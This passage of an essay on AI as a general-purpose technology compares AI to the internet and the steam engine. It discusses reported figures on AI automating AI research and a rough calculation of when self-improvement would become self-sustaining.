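### The internet as a closer comparison

Olson would compare AI to the internet instead of the steam engine. She argues that steam mainly changed physical work and transport, whereas AI also affects ideas, art, companionship and decisions. AI has also spread much faster. She adds that nobody seriously worried about a steam engine "going rogue and destroying civilization". Her main objection is that people have forgotten the harm steam did, so the comparison makes AI look better than it should. They still remember the internet's harms, some of which are returning with AI,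 including surveillance, misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies.

She exaggerates how slowly steam spread, dating its wide use to about 150 years after Watt. By 1870, about a century after his patent, it supplied nearly nine-tenths of Britain's power. But she is right about timing. According to Crafts, computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, before most people had heard of the internet. That is almost twice what steam added at its peak. Kishtainy also expects AI to have its effect sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, if computing is a guide.

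The internet is a less useful comparison than the steam boiler for understanding accidents and how to supervise a dangerous machine, because it carries what people and programs send and no national inspection service ever tested it before use. It is also of little use for understanding a technology that helps to design its own successor.

### AI that helps to improve AI

Steam engines helped to make more steam engines. They drained the mines that supplied their coal, and railways carried the coal to places that had none. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore accurate cylinders for Watt's engines, and steam later drove many such machine tools. All of this made engines cheaper or better, but people still had to work out the better designs. Computers came closer to designing their successors, because engineers have long used them to design new chips. AI agents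 now carry out part of AI research, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that steam is a good guide to AI.

Anthropic has tried to measure how large that part is. Mint describes the company's automation index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without people. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

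These are a company's figures about its own product, based on internal records such as Slack messages, and the index is a prototype. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that nearly all the evidence on this subject comes from what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would be harder to misread, such as the share of research spending that goes to machines instead of people.

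Even if the 26 per cent is right, it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go only about a third faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has run into this problem, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

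Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost every technology contributes to its own improvement in some way. They therefore ask how strong the effect is. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if better AI kept speeding up research without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. In most industries it works the other way. Improvements become harder to find, so even steady progress takes more and more research. For AI, acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than one:

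- how much the efficiency of training improves when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
- how much research effort grows with each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. This is the uncertain number.
- how many points the index gains as efficiency improves. They put this at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, research effort must increase by about 15 per cent per point to reach the threshold. The estimate of the actual increase is based on reports from Anthropic's engineers, who said that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since Claude Code launched in February 2025, when the benefit was still doubtful. Sixteen successive increases of 9 per cent multiply to about four, so the estimate is 9 per cent per point.

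At that rate, each round of feedback is smaller than the last. Suppose researchers make training 10 per cent more efficient. This adds about 0.6 points to the index, which raises research effort, and in turn efficiency, by about 5.5 per cent. The next round adds about 3 per cent, and the one after that less than 2. If each point raised research effort by 15 per cent instead, the rounds would stay about the same size.

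Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because engineers reported it themselves and because writing code is only part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. If Claude doubled the engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. However, researchers may run short of good data or of chips for experiments, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

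People may not notice when the threshold is crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that progress can be fast without being self-reinforcing, and that it can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it speed up. The effect can also arise across an industry whose companies share improvements, even if no single company reaches the threshold. Something similar happened with steam on a small scale. From 1811, a monthly report compared the performance of Cornwall's pumping engines, and engineers copied what worked. Their engines became much more efficient, but people still had to think of each improvement.

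Crossing the threshold would not by itself end the delay before AI has large economic effects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish skill at improving AI from the broader skills most work requires, and think the first is more likely to take off soon. Programs can quickly check whether a change makes training more efficient, but not whether a hospital has reorganised its wards well. Models could therefore improve much faster while firms still took years to change how they work.

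The lesson from boilers would weaken more. Engineers and legislators had decades to learn from machines that hardly changed, and they needed most of that time. If AI systems replaced one another every few weeks, inspectors would still be studying the failures of one model when companies were already using its successors.
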